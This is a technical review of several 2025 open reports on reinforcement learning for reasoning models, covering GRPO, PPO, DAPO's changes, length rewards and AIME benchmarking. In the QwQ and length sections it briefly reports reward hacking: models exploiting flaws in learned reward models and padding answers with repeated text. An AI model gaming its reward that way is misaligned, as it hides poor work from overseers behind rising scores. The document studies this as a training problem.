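# Open 2025 reports on scaling reinforcement learning for reasoning: Kimi k1.5, DAPO, QwQ and others

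## How the training works and what each group published

Reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model first writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words, and then gives a final answer. A program scores the answer, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can compare a final number with the known solution or run code against tests.

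OpenAI drew attention to the approach in 2024 with its model o1 but did not publish the training details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it had trained a 671-billion-parameter model this way. The model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Other groups published their own runs in the same few months. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, published *Kimi k1.5* (2025), and Alibaba's model team, Qwen, announced QwQ-32B. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one at StepFun and Tsinghua.

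All of this work bears on how much accuracy an extra unit of RL compute adds. Compute here means the processor time used to generate answers, score them and update the model. DeepSeek put its large run at 101,000 GPU hours, or about $202,000 at rental prices. Doubling that compute might have added ten points or half a point, depending on the shape of the curve of accuracy against compute, which can't be determined from a final score alone.

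### One training step

Suppose the answer to a competition question is 204. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one at random according to its probability, so the same question yields different attempts. It writes four complete answers, called rollouts. Only one ends in 204, so the checker gives that one a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0.

The procedure now has to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage each answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, compares each score with the average of its group. The result is the answer's advantage:

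$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. A gradient update, a small change to the model's weights, then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to their advantages. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so a false start that the model later corrected is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The method relies on such errors averaging out over many rollouts.

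If two of the four answers had been correct, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If all four had been correct, or none, every score would have equaled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

Real batches are larger. In each round of sampling, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers, 16 for each of 512 questions. It split them into 16 parts and made one gradient update per part. A "step" in its paper is one update, so one round of sampling, or rollout step, covers 16 of DeepSeek's steps. Other groups divide the work differently.

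### Clipping, PPO and two quantities to watch

By the second of those 16 updates, the model is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers, and large changes based on stale answers can wreck a run. The usual protection is clipping, which GRPO took over from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each token, let $\rho_t$ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training then maximizes the average over tokens of

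$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho_t$ between the two limits. Most implementations set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. A token in the correct answer that started with a probability of 0.50 then gains from being pushed up to 0.60. Beyond 0.60 the objective is flat and the push stops. For a token in a wrong answer, the downward push stops at 0.40. The right amount of room is less settled than the common default suggests. In the first RL stage of its main model DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which allows a token's probability to grow elevenfold, and it warned that low values cut off the learning signal for many tokens while high ones can make training unstable.

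PPO uses the same clipped objective but calculates advantages using a second model, the value network. It trains this network to predict, from a partly written answer, how much reward the finished answer will earn. A token gets credit when the answer earns more reward than predicted. PPO can therefore judge parts of an answer separately instead of giving the whole answer one number, but the value network is usually about as large as the model itself, so training needs more memory and compute. DeepSeek also doubts that the network can make this prediction for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise what it has written.

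Its own comparison only partly supports that argument. On a set of mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual value of λ, a setting that controls how much the advantage depends on the value network's intermediate predictions. With λ at 1.0, where the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token, PPO came close to GRPO. PPO's drawbacks in that experiment were therefore mostly the extra computing resources and tuning it needs. Hu and colleagues chose PPO for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

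The KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty lowers the training objective when the model's probabilities drift from those of a reference copy. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero omit the penalty.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. When it falls very low, the four answers in the example are nearly identical. They are then likely to be all correct or all wrong, in which case the advantage formula gives each answer zero and the model learns nothing from them.

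### AIME 2024 and the run to match

Most of the groups used AIME 2024 as their main test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a competition for high-school students. The 2024 set has 30 problems with whole-number answers, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the groups average the results of many attempts at each problem. DeepSeek used 64 attempts, *DAPO* used 32, and Hu and colleagues used 16. This average is written pass@1 or avg@32. A majority vote over many attempts gives higher scores, and it raised the score of DeepSeek's large model from 77.9% to 86.7%.

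Averaging over repeated samples reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which 30 problems the examiners set. If a model always solved half of such problems and always failed the rest, its score on a fresh set of 30 would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. Two models tested on the same 30 problems share some of that variation, but a one-point lead still amounts to only about a third of a problem.

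There is also some evidence of tuning to AIME 2024. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several RL-trained versions of a small DeepSeek model. Two had improved modestly, mainly on AIME 2024, but the gains did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model scores 48.1 on AIME 2024 and 36.0 on AIME 2025, though a harder exam could explain part of that drop.

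AIME 2024 is probably no longer useful for comparing leading models. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes the 2025 problems as already solved when they were released, citing 93.3% for xAI's Grok-3, and the 2024 problems are unlikely to separate today's best systems any better. Scores still vary widely among smaller models. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) lists AIME 2024 scores from 1.4 for a 3-billion-parameter model to 69.4 for a 4-billion-parameter model after RL. The runs described here score in or near that range, so the test can still measure their progress.

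In a side experiment, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2.5-32B, a freely available 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B. "Zero" means that RL began directly on the base model, which had learned to predict text but had seen no supervised examples of long reasoning. Training used GRPO, with 16 answers per question and at most 32,768 tokens per answer. After more than 10,000 updates of 512 answers each, or over five million rollouts, the model reached 47.0 on AIME 2024, a score that others tried to match.

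Anyone with enough hardware could download the same starting model and try to reproduce DeepSeek's result. The DAPO team's first attempt, using plain GRPO, reached only 30 points on the AIME math benchmark. The team noted that other groups had run into similar trouble, and it suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details.

### The four reports side by side

| | Kimi k1.5 | QwQ-32B | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
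|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | March 2025 | March 2025 | By March 2025 |
| Starting model | Moonshot's own text-and-image model | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B, also smaller versions |
| Supervised warm-up | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Algorithm | Variant of mirror descent, no value network | Not stated | Modified GRPO | PPO with value network |
| Length budget in training | Context of 128,000 tokens | Not stated | 20,480 tokens | Not stated |
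| Released | Training curves | Weights | Weights, code, data, curves | Weights, code, data, curves |
| AIME 2024 | 77.5 | Close to DeepSeek-R1's 79.8 | 50 | 48.1 |

The scores in the last row can't be used to rank the RL methods. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the same model as DeepSeek's reference run, also without a warm-up, so comparing their scores with its 47 is reasonable. Kimi k1.5 and QwQ-32B began RL after supervised training on worked examples, which accounts for an unknown share of their scores.

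That share could be large. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained the same Qwen2.5-32B only by imitation, on fewer than 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model outperformed models trained with RL on tens of thousands of problems, including DAPO's and Open-Reasoner-Zero's. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* lists a score of 46.5 on AIME 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, with no RL of its own. DeepSeek's reference run achieved about the same score with more than four times the parameters.

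### QwQ-32B

QwQ-32B has the highest AIME score of the three runs built on Qwen2.5-32B and by far the least documentation. Qwen released the weights in early March 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use. The announcement is 742 words long, according to Qwen's blog index.

Qwen began the training from what it calls a cold-start checkpoint. Despite the name, the term refers to a model that has already been prepared for RL. DeepSeek uses "cold-start data" for the worked examples a model is trained on before RL, and Qwen's model card lists supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. Qwen does not disclose what those examples were, how many there were, or who or what wrote them.

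Qwen's first RL stage covered only mathematics and code. A checker compared final answers with known solutions, and a server ran the model's programs against prepared test cases. Qwen used these instead of a learned reward model, a neural network that estimates how good an answer is. DeepSeek had made the same choice for its reasoning tasks because a model under heavy training tends to exploit flaws in such a network. When DeepSeek trained against a learned reward model for helpfulness, it saw the reward rise while performance on programming contests fell.

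Qwen then ran a second, short stage to improve general abilities, such as following instructions, matching human preferences and using tools. This stage did use a learned reward model, together with rule-based checks, and Qwen reports no significant drop in mathematics or coding. Keeping the stage short is consistent with DeepSeek's experience. The second RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked the same kind of reward exploitation.

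Qwen published a chart comparing QwQ-32B with DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and OpenAI's o1-mini. According to BD TechTalks' *Alibaba’s QwQ-32B reasoning model matches DeepSeek-R1, outperforms OpenAI o1-mini* (2025), QwQ-32B nearly matches R1 on mathematics and coding and beats the other models in the chart, but trails o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3, which the chart did not include. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME 2024 and 65.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

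QwQ-32B's match with R1 is impressive, but comparing their total parameter counts, 32 billion and 671 billion, exaggerates the achievement. R1 activates only 37 billion parameters per token, so the two models need roughly similar computation per token, although QwQ-32B needs far less memory.

The announcement's key claim about the effect of RL compute is that both domains showed "continuous improvement" as training went on. No curve supports this, and the published chart compares only finished models. Neither the announcement nor the model card gives the number of training steps or the amount of compute. Alibaba (2025) credits "continuous RL scaling" for the result in its press release but doesn't give these figures either.

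A reader can infer that accuracy was higher late in the first stage than early in it, and that a warm-up followed by RL can bring this base model to about R1's level. The reader can't tell how fast accuracy improved or whether the improvement was slowing when Qwen stopped training.

In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with published checkpoints starts at 24.8 on AIME 2024. It reaches 55.0 after 100 RL steps, 58.8 after 500 and 69.4 after 1,200. Calling this "continuous improvement" would be accurate, but it would leave out the slowdown between steps 100 and 500, when a team might reasonably have stopped training and missed the later gain of more than 10 points.

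Scores from an earlier Qwen model can't supply the missing scaling curve, because such a curve tracks one recipe at several known amounts of compute. Qwen released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, and tables in both *Kimi k1.5* and Hu and colleagues' paper list its AIME 2024 score as 50.0. Four months later, the full QwQ-32B scored nearly 30 points higher at the same size. The amount of compute used to train each model is unknown. Qwen also hasn't said whether the two models shared a warm-up, training problems or a length budget, or whether the second continued from the first. Better worked examples in the warm-up could account for much of the gap, and so could a longer RL run.

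## Training with longer answers in Kimi k1.5

*Kimi k1.5* includes much of what Qwen left out, such as the training procedure and curves of accuracy and answer length over a run. Moonshot attributes a large share of the gains to longer answers during RL, in a context of up to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy and length rise together in the curves, but causation is harder to show, and later experiments suggest that the extra length caused only part of the extra accuracy.

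### Choosing problems and preparing the model

Moonshot collected problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, some of them with images. To rate their difficulty, it sampled ten answers to each problem from a model that had finished supervised training, and treated problems with fewer correct answers as harder.

A model can guess the right final answer, and a program that checks only that answer will reward the guess. Moonshot therefore excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also excluded proofs, which are hard to check automatically. For general questions, it had a model answer without reasoning and removed every question the model guessed correctly within eight attempts.

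Moonshot next gave the model a supervised warm-up on a small set of long worked solutions with verified answers, which it obtained by prompting. The solutions show planning, checking and the exploration of alternatives. This kind of warm-up can affect how much RL helps. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either long or short solutions before RL. RL then raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by more than three points after the long solutions and by almost nothing after the short ones.

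During RL, Moonshot moved from easier problems to harder ones, because early in training the model rarely solves a hard problem and most of the compute used on it is wasted. It also sampled problems in proportion to the model's failure rate on each, so a problem with a 20% success rate came up four times as often as one with 80%. In Moonshot's comparison, the easy-then-hard order beat uniform sampling.

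### The update rule

Moonshot's algorithm is a variant of mirror descent. At the start of each iteration the current model becomes the reference. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from that reference. This problem has an exact solution: multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. A neural network can't jump straight to that solution, so Moonshot moves it there in gradient steps. For $k$ sampled answers $y_j$ with scores $r_j$ and mean score $\bar r$, each step follows

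$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[(r_j-\bar r)\,\nabla\log \pi_\theta(y_j)\;-\;\frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference. The first term compares each answer with the group's average, as GRPO does. The second pulls the model back toward the reference, a job that GRPO leaves mainly to clipping. Strictly, the derivation calls for τ times the logarithm of the rescaling factor in place of $\bar r$. The two converge as τ grows, and Moonshot found that the mean worked well in practice.

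In the earlier example, with one correct answer out of four, the correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO would divide both by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. Moonshot's formula avoids this because it leaves out the division.

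Kimi k1.5's training also uses no value network. DeepSeek doubted the accuracy of such a network, but Moonshot's objection would apply even to a perfect one. Suppose that partway through a solution, the model can take either a step that leads directly to the answer or a wrong step. A perfect value network would rate the wrong step lower, and training would discourage it. But Moonshot wants the model to learn trial and error, which includes making a mistake, recovering and reaching the correct answer. Moonshot's update, like GRPO's, reinforces the whole sequence, including the mistake.

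The argument is weaker than it first appears, because a perfect value network would also reward the recovery. Its predicted reward would fall at the error and rise again when the model catches it. Unlike such a network, Moonshot's method reinforces the error itself, which seems worthwhile only if models recover fairly often. *Re²* (2026) cut incorrect answers short and had the model continue from the cut. The more of the answer it kept, the further accuracy fell below that of a fresh start, and for most of these answers accuracy had already dropped significantly within the first 20%. Because the test used incorrect answers, it probably overstates how often models fail to recover from an error. Moonshot presents its argument as a hypothesis and reports no matching run with a value network.

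### Partial rollouts

A batch of answers takes as long to generate as its longest answer. If most answers run to 5,000 tokens and one runs to 100,000, most of the processors finish early and wait. Moonshot therefore limits how many tokens the model can add to an answer in one iteration. An answer that reaches the limit is saved, and the model continues it in the next iteration. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, say, an answer of 128,000 tokens would take four iterations, during which other processors could complete many shorter ones.

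The model must still generate every token of a 128,000-token answer, but this length becomes practical because the rest of the system keeps working in the meantime and the model never has to regenerate the stored part. Moonshot also detects repeated text and ends those answers early. The drawback is that an older version of the model wrote the beginning of a long answer, so part of the training data is stale. Moonshot can leave these segments out of the loss calculation.

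### The length reward

Answers grew much longer during RL, and Moonshot wanted to restrain the growth because long answers are expensive both in training and in use. For each group of answers to the same problem, it calculates

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\text{len}_i - \text{len}_{\min}}{\text{len}_{\max} - \text{len}_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives λ as an additional reward. A wrong answer receives λ only if λ is negative, and zero otherwise, so a short wrong answer gets no bonus. If all the answers have the same length, the additional reward is zero.

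The table gives an example with four answers, of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. It lists each answer's total score and that score's distance from the group's mean. The total score is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, plus the length reward. Moonshot multiplies the length reward by a weight before adding it; the example uses a weight of 1.

| Length in tokens | λ | All four correct: score | Distance from mean | Only the shortest wrong: score | Distance from mean |
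|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.44 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 | +0.19 | 1.25 | +0.56 |
| 6,000 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.06 | 1.0 | +0.31 |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.56 | 0.5 | −0.19 |

When all four answers are correct, only the length reward distinguishes them, so training favors the shorter ones. In the other case, the 10,000-token answer is correct, and its reward would be 0.25 above the mean without the length reward. With the length reward it falls below the mean, so training makes a correct answer less likely. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this change of sign as a general weakness of length penalties. In this example, a length-reward weight below about 0.57 would prevent it.

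Moonshot found in preliminary experiments that the penalty could slow early training, so it trains without the penalty at first and then applies it at a constant strength. The table suggests a possible reason for the slowdown. Early on, the model produces few correct answers to hard problems, and if those are long, the penalty weakens or reverses the signal from them.

### What Moonshot measured

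The main curves track accuracy and answer length over about 150 iterations on mathematics problems, for an internal model much smaller than the released one. Accuracy and length rise together, and length grows faster on the harder benchmarks. For the released model, Moonshot reports only final scores, such as 77.5 on AIME 2024 and 96.2 on MATH-500, and that scores on hard benchmarks kept improving as the context grew to 128,000 tokens.

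Moonshot also plotted accuracy against average answer length at successive points in training and fitted a straight line for each benchmark. The line for AIME rises 3.4 points for every additional 1,000 tokens.

Another experiment compared models of two sizes. The larger one was more accurate at first, but the smaller one reached comparable accuracy after RL by writing longer answers. The larger model generally needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy. Moonshot concludes that a large model writing longer answers gives the highest accuracy, but that a small model with long answers may be a reasonable choice on a limited budget.

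Moonshot also tested its algorithm against ReST, an older method that trains a model on its best answers but doesn't train it to avoid wrong ones. Moonshot's algorithm needed fewer training samples to reach the same accuracy. This is good evidence that learning from wrong answers helps, though it doesn't isolate the effect of answer length.

Finally, Moonshot tried four ways of transferring the long-answer model's ability to a model with short answers:

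- averaging the weights of the two models
- fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer out of eight
- training on pairs in which the shortest correct answer is preferred to a longer one
- running a second phase of RL with the length penalty and a much lower maximum length

The second phase of RL produced the most token-efficient model, which scored 60.8 on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens. That is more than three quarters of the long-answer model's score, so the model could use much of what RL had taught it without writing very long answers. The gap of almost 17 points could come from the shorter answers, the compression process, or both.

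### Whether longer answers cause higher accuracy

The slope of 3.4 points per 1,000 tokens comes from comparing successive versions of one model. The later versions write longer answers, but they have also had more training. The plot would look the same if each iteration made the model slightly better at algebra and, for unrelated reasons, slightly wordier. The slope therefore can't predict how a finished model's score would change if it were allowed another 1,000 tokens.

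Accuracy can rise without longer answers. Yeo and colleagues applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and raised its MATH-500 score from 52.0 to 77.4. Its answers shortened at first and then lengthened, but never exceeded their original length. Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, the base model behind DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 8.7 to 28.3 while its average answer shrank from 2,909 tokens to 1,880.

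Answers can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to better reasoning. The original GRPO loss divides each answer's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, each token of the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty. The loss therefore favors longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones. Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, and compared the result with the original on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the original loss, answers kept getting longer after reward gains had slowed. The corrected version reached similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that, with a similar loss, training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

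This bias can't explain all of the growth, because answers also lengthened under the corrected loss as reward improved. It also may not apply to Kimi k1.5, whose published formula doesn't divide by length. The training code might still do so, but Moonshot has not released it. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, divided by length although the PPO formula doesn't.

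A model can also lengthen its answers by repeating itself. Yeo and colleagues first trained with a plain correctness reward and a 16,000-token window. Answers grew until many of them overran the window, and accuracy fell. They then switched to a reward that favored short correct answers but penalized short wrong answers more than long wrong ones, so that the model would think longer when it was likely to fail. Moonshot's length reward, by contrast, penalizes long wrong answers. Training became more stable under the new reward, but with enough compute the model began to pad its answers to hard questions with repeated text. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches. A penalty on repeated phrases made the answers shorter and improved the scores.

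### DeepScaleR's staged budgets

If answers can grow longer through padding, training might work better with a low length limit that is raised later. Luo, Tan and colleagues did this with DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built from one of DeepSeek's distilled models. They first limited the context to 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000 at step 1,040 and to 24,000 at step 1,520. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. A later model card from the same project, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, gives scores of 33, 38 and 43 for the three stages.

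Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *FastCuRL* that training began with a short limit on answer length because many of the long answers contained repetitive text that added little to the reasoning. The initial limit cut off more than 40% of the training samples. The team raised it when answers began to lengthen again, and a second time when gains at 16,000 tokens leveled off.

The renewed improvement after that plateau suggests that the limit had begun to hold the model back. But each stage also added training steps, and no reported run stayed at 8,000 tokens throughout. Song and colleagues reached the same 43.1 in about half as many steps by also sorting the training problems by question length, so the budget schedule was not the only factor. Separating the effect of budget from that of training time requires runs that differ only in budget, such as a later test that compared 14,000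 tokens with 32,000.

Luo and colleagues estimate that copying DeepSeek's setup would have taken at least 70,000 GPU hours, about 18 times the 3,800 they used. That estimate assumes about 8,000 steps, while DeepScaleR ran for about 1,750. Running fewer steps therefore accounts for a factor of roughly 4.6 in the saving, and using less compute per step accounts for the remaining factor of about four.

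Yeo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same model with windows of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on equal numbers of samples. The 8,000-token window worked best. They suspect that a model needs more training before it can make use of a larger window, which would also help explain why a staged budget works.

### Training runs with controlled length

Several groups have since shortened answers with little or no loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't change the reward, but they change which answers the model learns from. For each problem they generate 16 answers and keep eight, in about the original proportion of correct to incorrect, favoring short correct answers and long incorrect ones. Training then makes short answers more likely and long ones less likely. When they continued training DeepScaleR, their method and ordinary GRPO both reached 40.8 on AIME 2024, but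 the average answer had 6,285 tokens instead of 9,674, though their method generated twice as many answers per problem during training. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports cutting answer length by more than 70% with accuracy restored, and finds that the details of the RL optimization matter more than the design of the length penalty.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) tests the link between length and accuracy most directly. The researchers trained many copies of three small models, varying the method and strength of length control. For each model and task, every copy trained on the same data for the same number of steps, whereas the points on Moonshot's plot represent different amounts of training. Accuracy often rose with length to a peak and then leveled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers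 of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a length penalty, when its answers averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

That gap is less than two problems out of 30. The pattern is more convincing for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy dropped at the longest settings on all four mathematics tests. It is weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, where the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized one. All three models have at most four billion parameters and were trained with a 16,000-token limit, so accuracy could peak at a different length for a model of Kimi k1.5's size.

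Nohara and colleagues found that, even where average accuracy fell, longer reasoning made the most common answer correct on more problems but also scattered more of the individual attempts away from it. For example, if a model attempts a problem ten times, gives the right answer four times and gives six different wrong answers once each, its most common answer is right although its average accuracy is only 40%. *DeepCompress* (2025) likewise found that longer responses to the same problem cover more of the potentially correct solutions, and warns that constant pressure toward short answers may limit what a model can solve. Someone who plans to take a majority vote over many attempts may therefore want longer answers than someone who will use a single attempt.

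The benefit also depends on the problem. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), answer length made little difference to Qwen3 models' accuracy on questions that were easy or very hard for them. On questions they sometimes solved, accuracy peaked near the typical length of their correct answers. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared answers that followed the same plan and differed only in how many words they used to carry it out. In ordinary samples from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, longer answers were more often wrong, with a correlation of −0.25, largely because the model writes more on problems it is less able to solve. Among answers with the same plan, the relationship almost vanished for models that had learned to reason independently. Extra tokens did help some of the other models, and in DeepSeek's, the useful tokens tended to be those that checked a result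 or substituted it back into the problem.

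## Keeping a long run improving in DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero

ByteDance's first RL run on Qwen2.5-32B used plain GRPO and stalled at 30 on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's run on the same base model. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly, the sampled answers to some questions became nearly identical, rewards were noisy, and training was unstable. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) stalled at a similar level, raising the same base model from 4.5 to 27.2 with GRPO, though it used only about 8,000 problems from standard training sets.

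DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua, made four changes to GRPO and scored 50 on AIME 2024. Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Hu and colleagues, scored 48.1 using PPO with almost no modifications.

### DAPO's four changes

**A higher upper clip.** With the usual ε of 0.2, clipping lets a token's probability rise to at most 1.2 times its old value. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restricts it. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Likely tokens can therefore become near-certain, while unlikely ones, which may open a different approach to the problem, barely gain. DAPO reports that the tokens hitting the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

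DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, so the token at 0.01 may rise to 0.0128. These small increases compound because the limit resets at every rollout step. If the token rose to its limit at every step, it would get from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 steps, compared with 22 under the old setting. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens to zero, and the model would then stop sampling them.

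DeepSeek used a much looser clip in its main model, with ε at 10, and this may be one of the details ByteDance was missing. This is a guess, because *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't give ε for the run on Qwen2.5-32B.

**Resampling.** GRPO gets no gradient from a question when all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong. Such questions become more common as the model improves. If it solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 answers will be correct 44% of the time, and at 99% the figure is 85%. The gradient then depends on fewer questions and becomes noisier. DAPO discards these questions and keeps sampling until it has 512 with mixed results. This requires generating more answers, but the team found that total training time hardly changed. The longest answers determine how long a round of sampling takes, and the run needed fewer steps.

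**Averaging over tokens.** Because the original GRPO loss divides by answer length, each token in a long answer counts for less. The model therefore learns too little from good long solutions, and training does too little to discourage long stretches of gibberish or repetition. Under this loss, the team saw both entropy and answer length grow in an unhealthy way. DAPO averages over all the tokens at once:

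$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_t\big)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of tokens in all the answers. A 9,000-token answer now has nine times the weight of a 1,000-token answer.

**Overlong answers.** DAPO cuts answers off at 20,480 tokens. An answer that hits the limit usually has no final result to check and is penalized by default, even if its reasoning was sound. When the team left these answers out of the loss, training became more stable and accuracy rose. The team also designed a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to 1 point at 20,480. DAPO scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, earns 0.5. DAPO applies no length penalty below 16,384 tokens, unlike Kimi k1.5, whose length reward favors shorter answers at any length.

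The team also rewrote its 17,000 training problems to have whole-number answers, which reduced errors in the checker. One problem had the answer $11-2\sqrt{6}$. The rewritten version describes the answer as $k-m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k+m+n$, which is 19.

### How much each change contributed

The team added the changes one at a time and reported the score after each. The released code builds on verl, an open-source library for RL training. verl's *Recipe* (2025) lists later re-runs of three of the configurations.

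| Configuration | Original score | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + masking of overlong answers | 36 | – |
| + higher upper clip | 38 | – |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 | 44 |
| + averaging over tokens | 42 | 50 |
| + resampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 52 |

The gain from a change depends on which changes are already in place, so the original column doesn't establish that resampling is worth eight points and token averaging one. Suppose that two changes both prevent entropy collapse, and that either alone would add eight points but both together would add nine. The first one added would appear to add eight points, and the second only one.

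The split is quite different in the re-runs, where token averaging adds six points and resampling adds two. The re-runs aren't strictly comparable either, because the 44-point one used different GPUs and an older software version. The two changes together add eight or nine points in both columns, which is a safer conclusion than either split.

The table has another problem. Its second row attributes six points to masking, but according to verl, most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without masking because it overlaps with the gradual penalty. The result for the whole package is much firmer. The original run, which scored 50, used ByteDance's internal code, as the README for *DAPO* explains, so the re-run's score of 52 is useful evidence that the released version works too.

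### Signs of trouble during a run

The team recommends watching answer length, training reward and entropy. Length usually grows as the model explores more complex reasoning, but it can stagnate or fall for long periods, so the team reads it together with validation accuracy. Growing length can be a bad sign too. Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of answers that hit the length limit and the average length of those that ended normally. For most of their models, fewer than 5% of answers hit the limit, while the answers that ended normally grew longer. For Mistral-7B the share was high, and many of the answers were incoherent text in several languages.

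Training reward rose steadily in most of ByteDance's runs, but the final reward correlated only weakly with validation accuracy. The team attributes the weak correlation to overfitting to the training problems.

Entropy should stay high enough that answers vary, but not so high that they turn into gibberish. DAPO reports that a slow upward trend helped. That benefit may be specific to its recipe, since a later ByteDance run ended with lower entropy than DAPO's and scored ten points higher.

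*DAPO* used AIME 2024, the benchmark on which it reports a score of 50, as its validation set. If the team used validation scores to choose settings or to decide which checkpoint to report, the 50 somewhat overstates performance on new problems.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero's plainer recipe

Hu and colleagues started from the same base model and kept PPO close to its standard form. They used a value network, symmetric clipping with ε at 0.2, no KL penalty, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They found it critical to set PPO's two discount factors, λ and γ, to exactly 1, although both are often set slightly lower.

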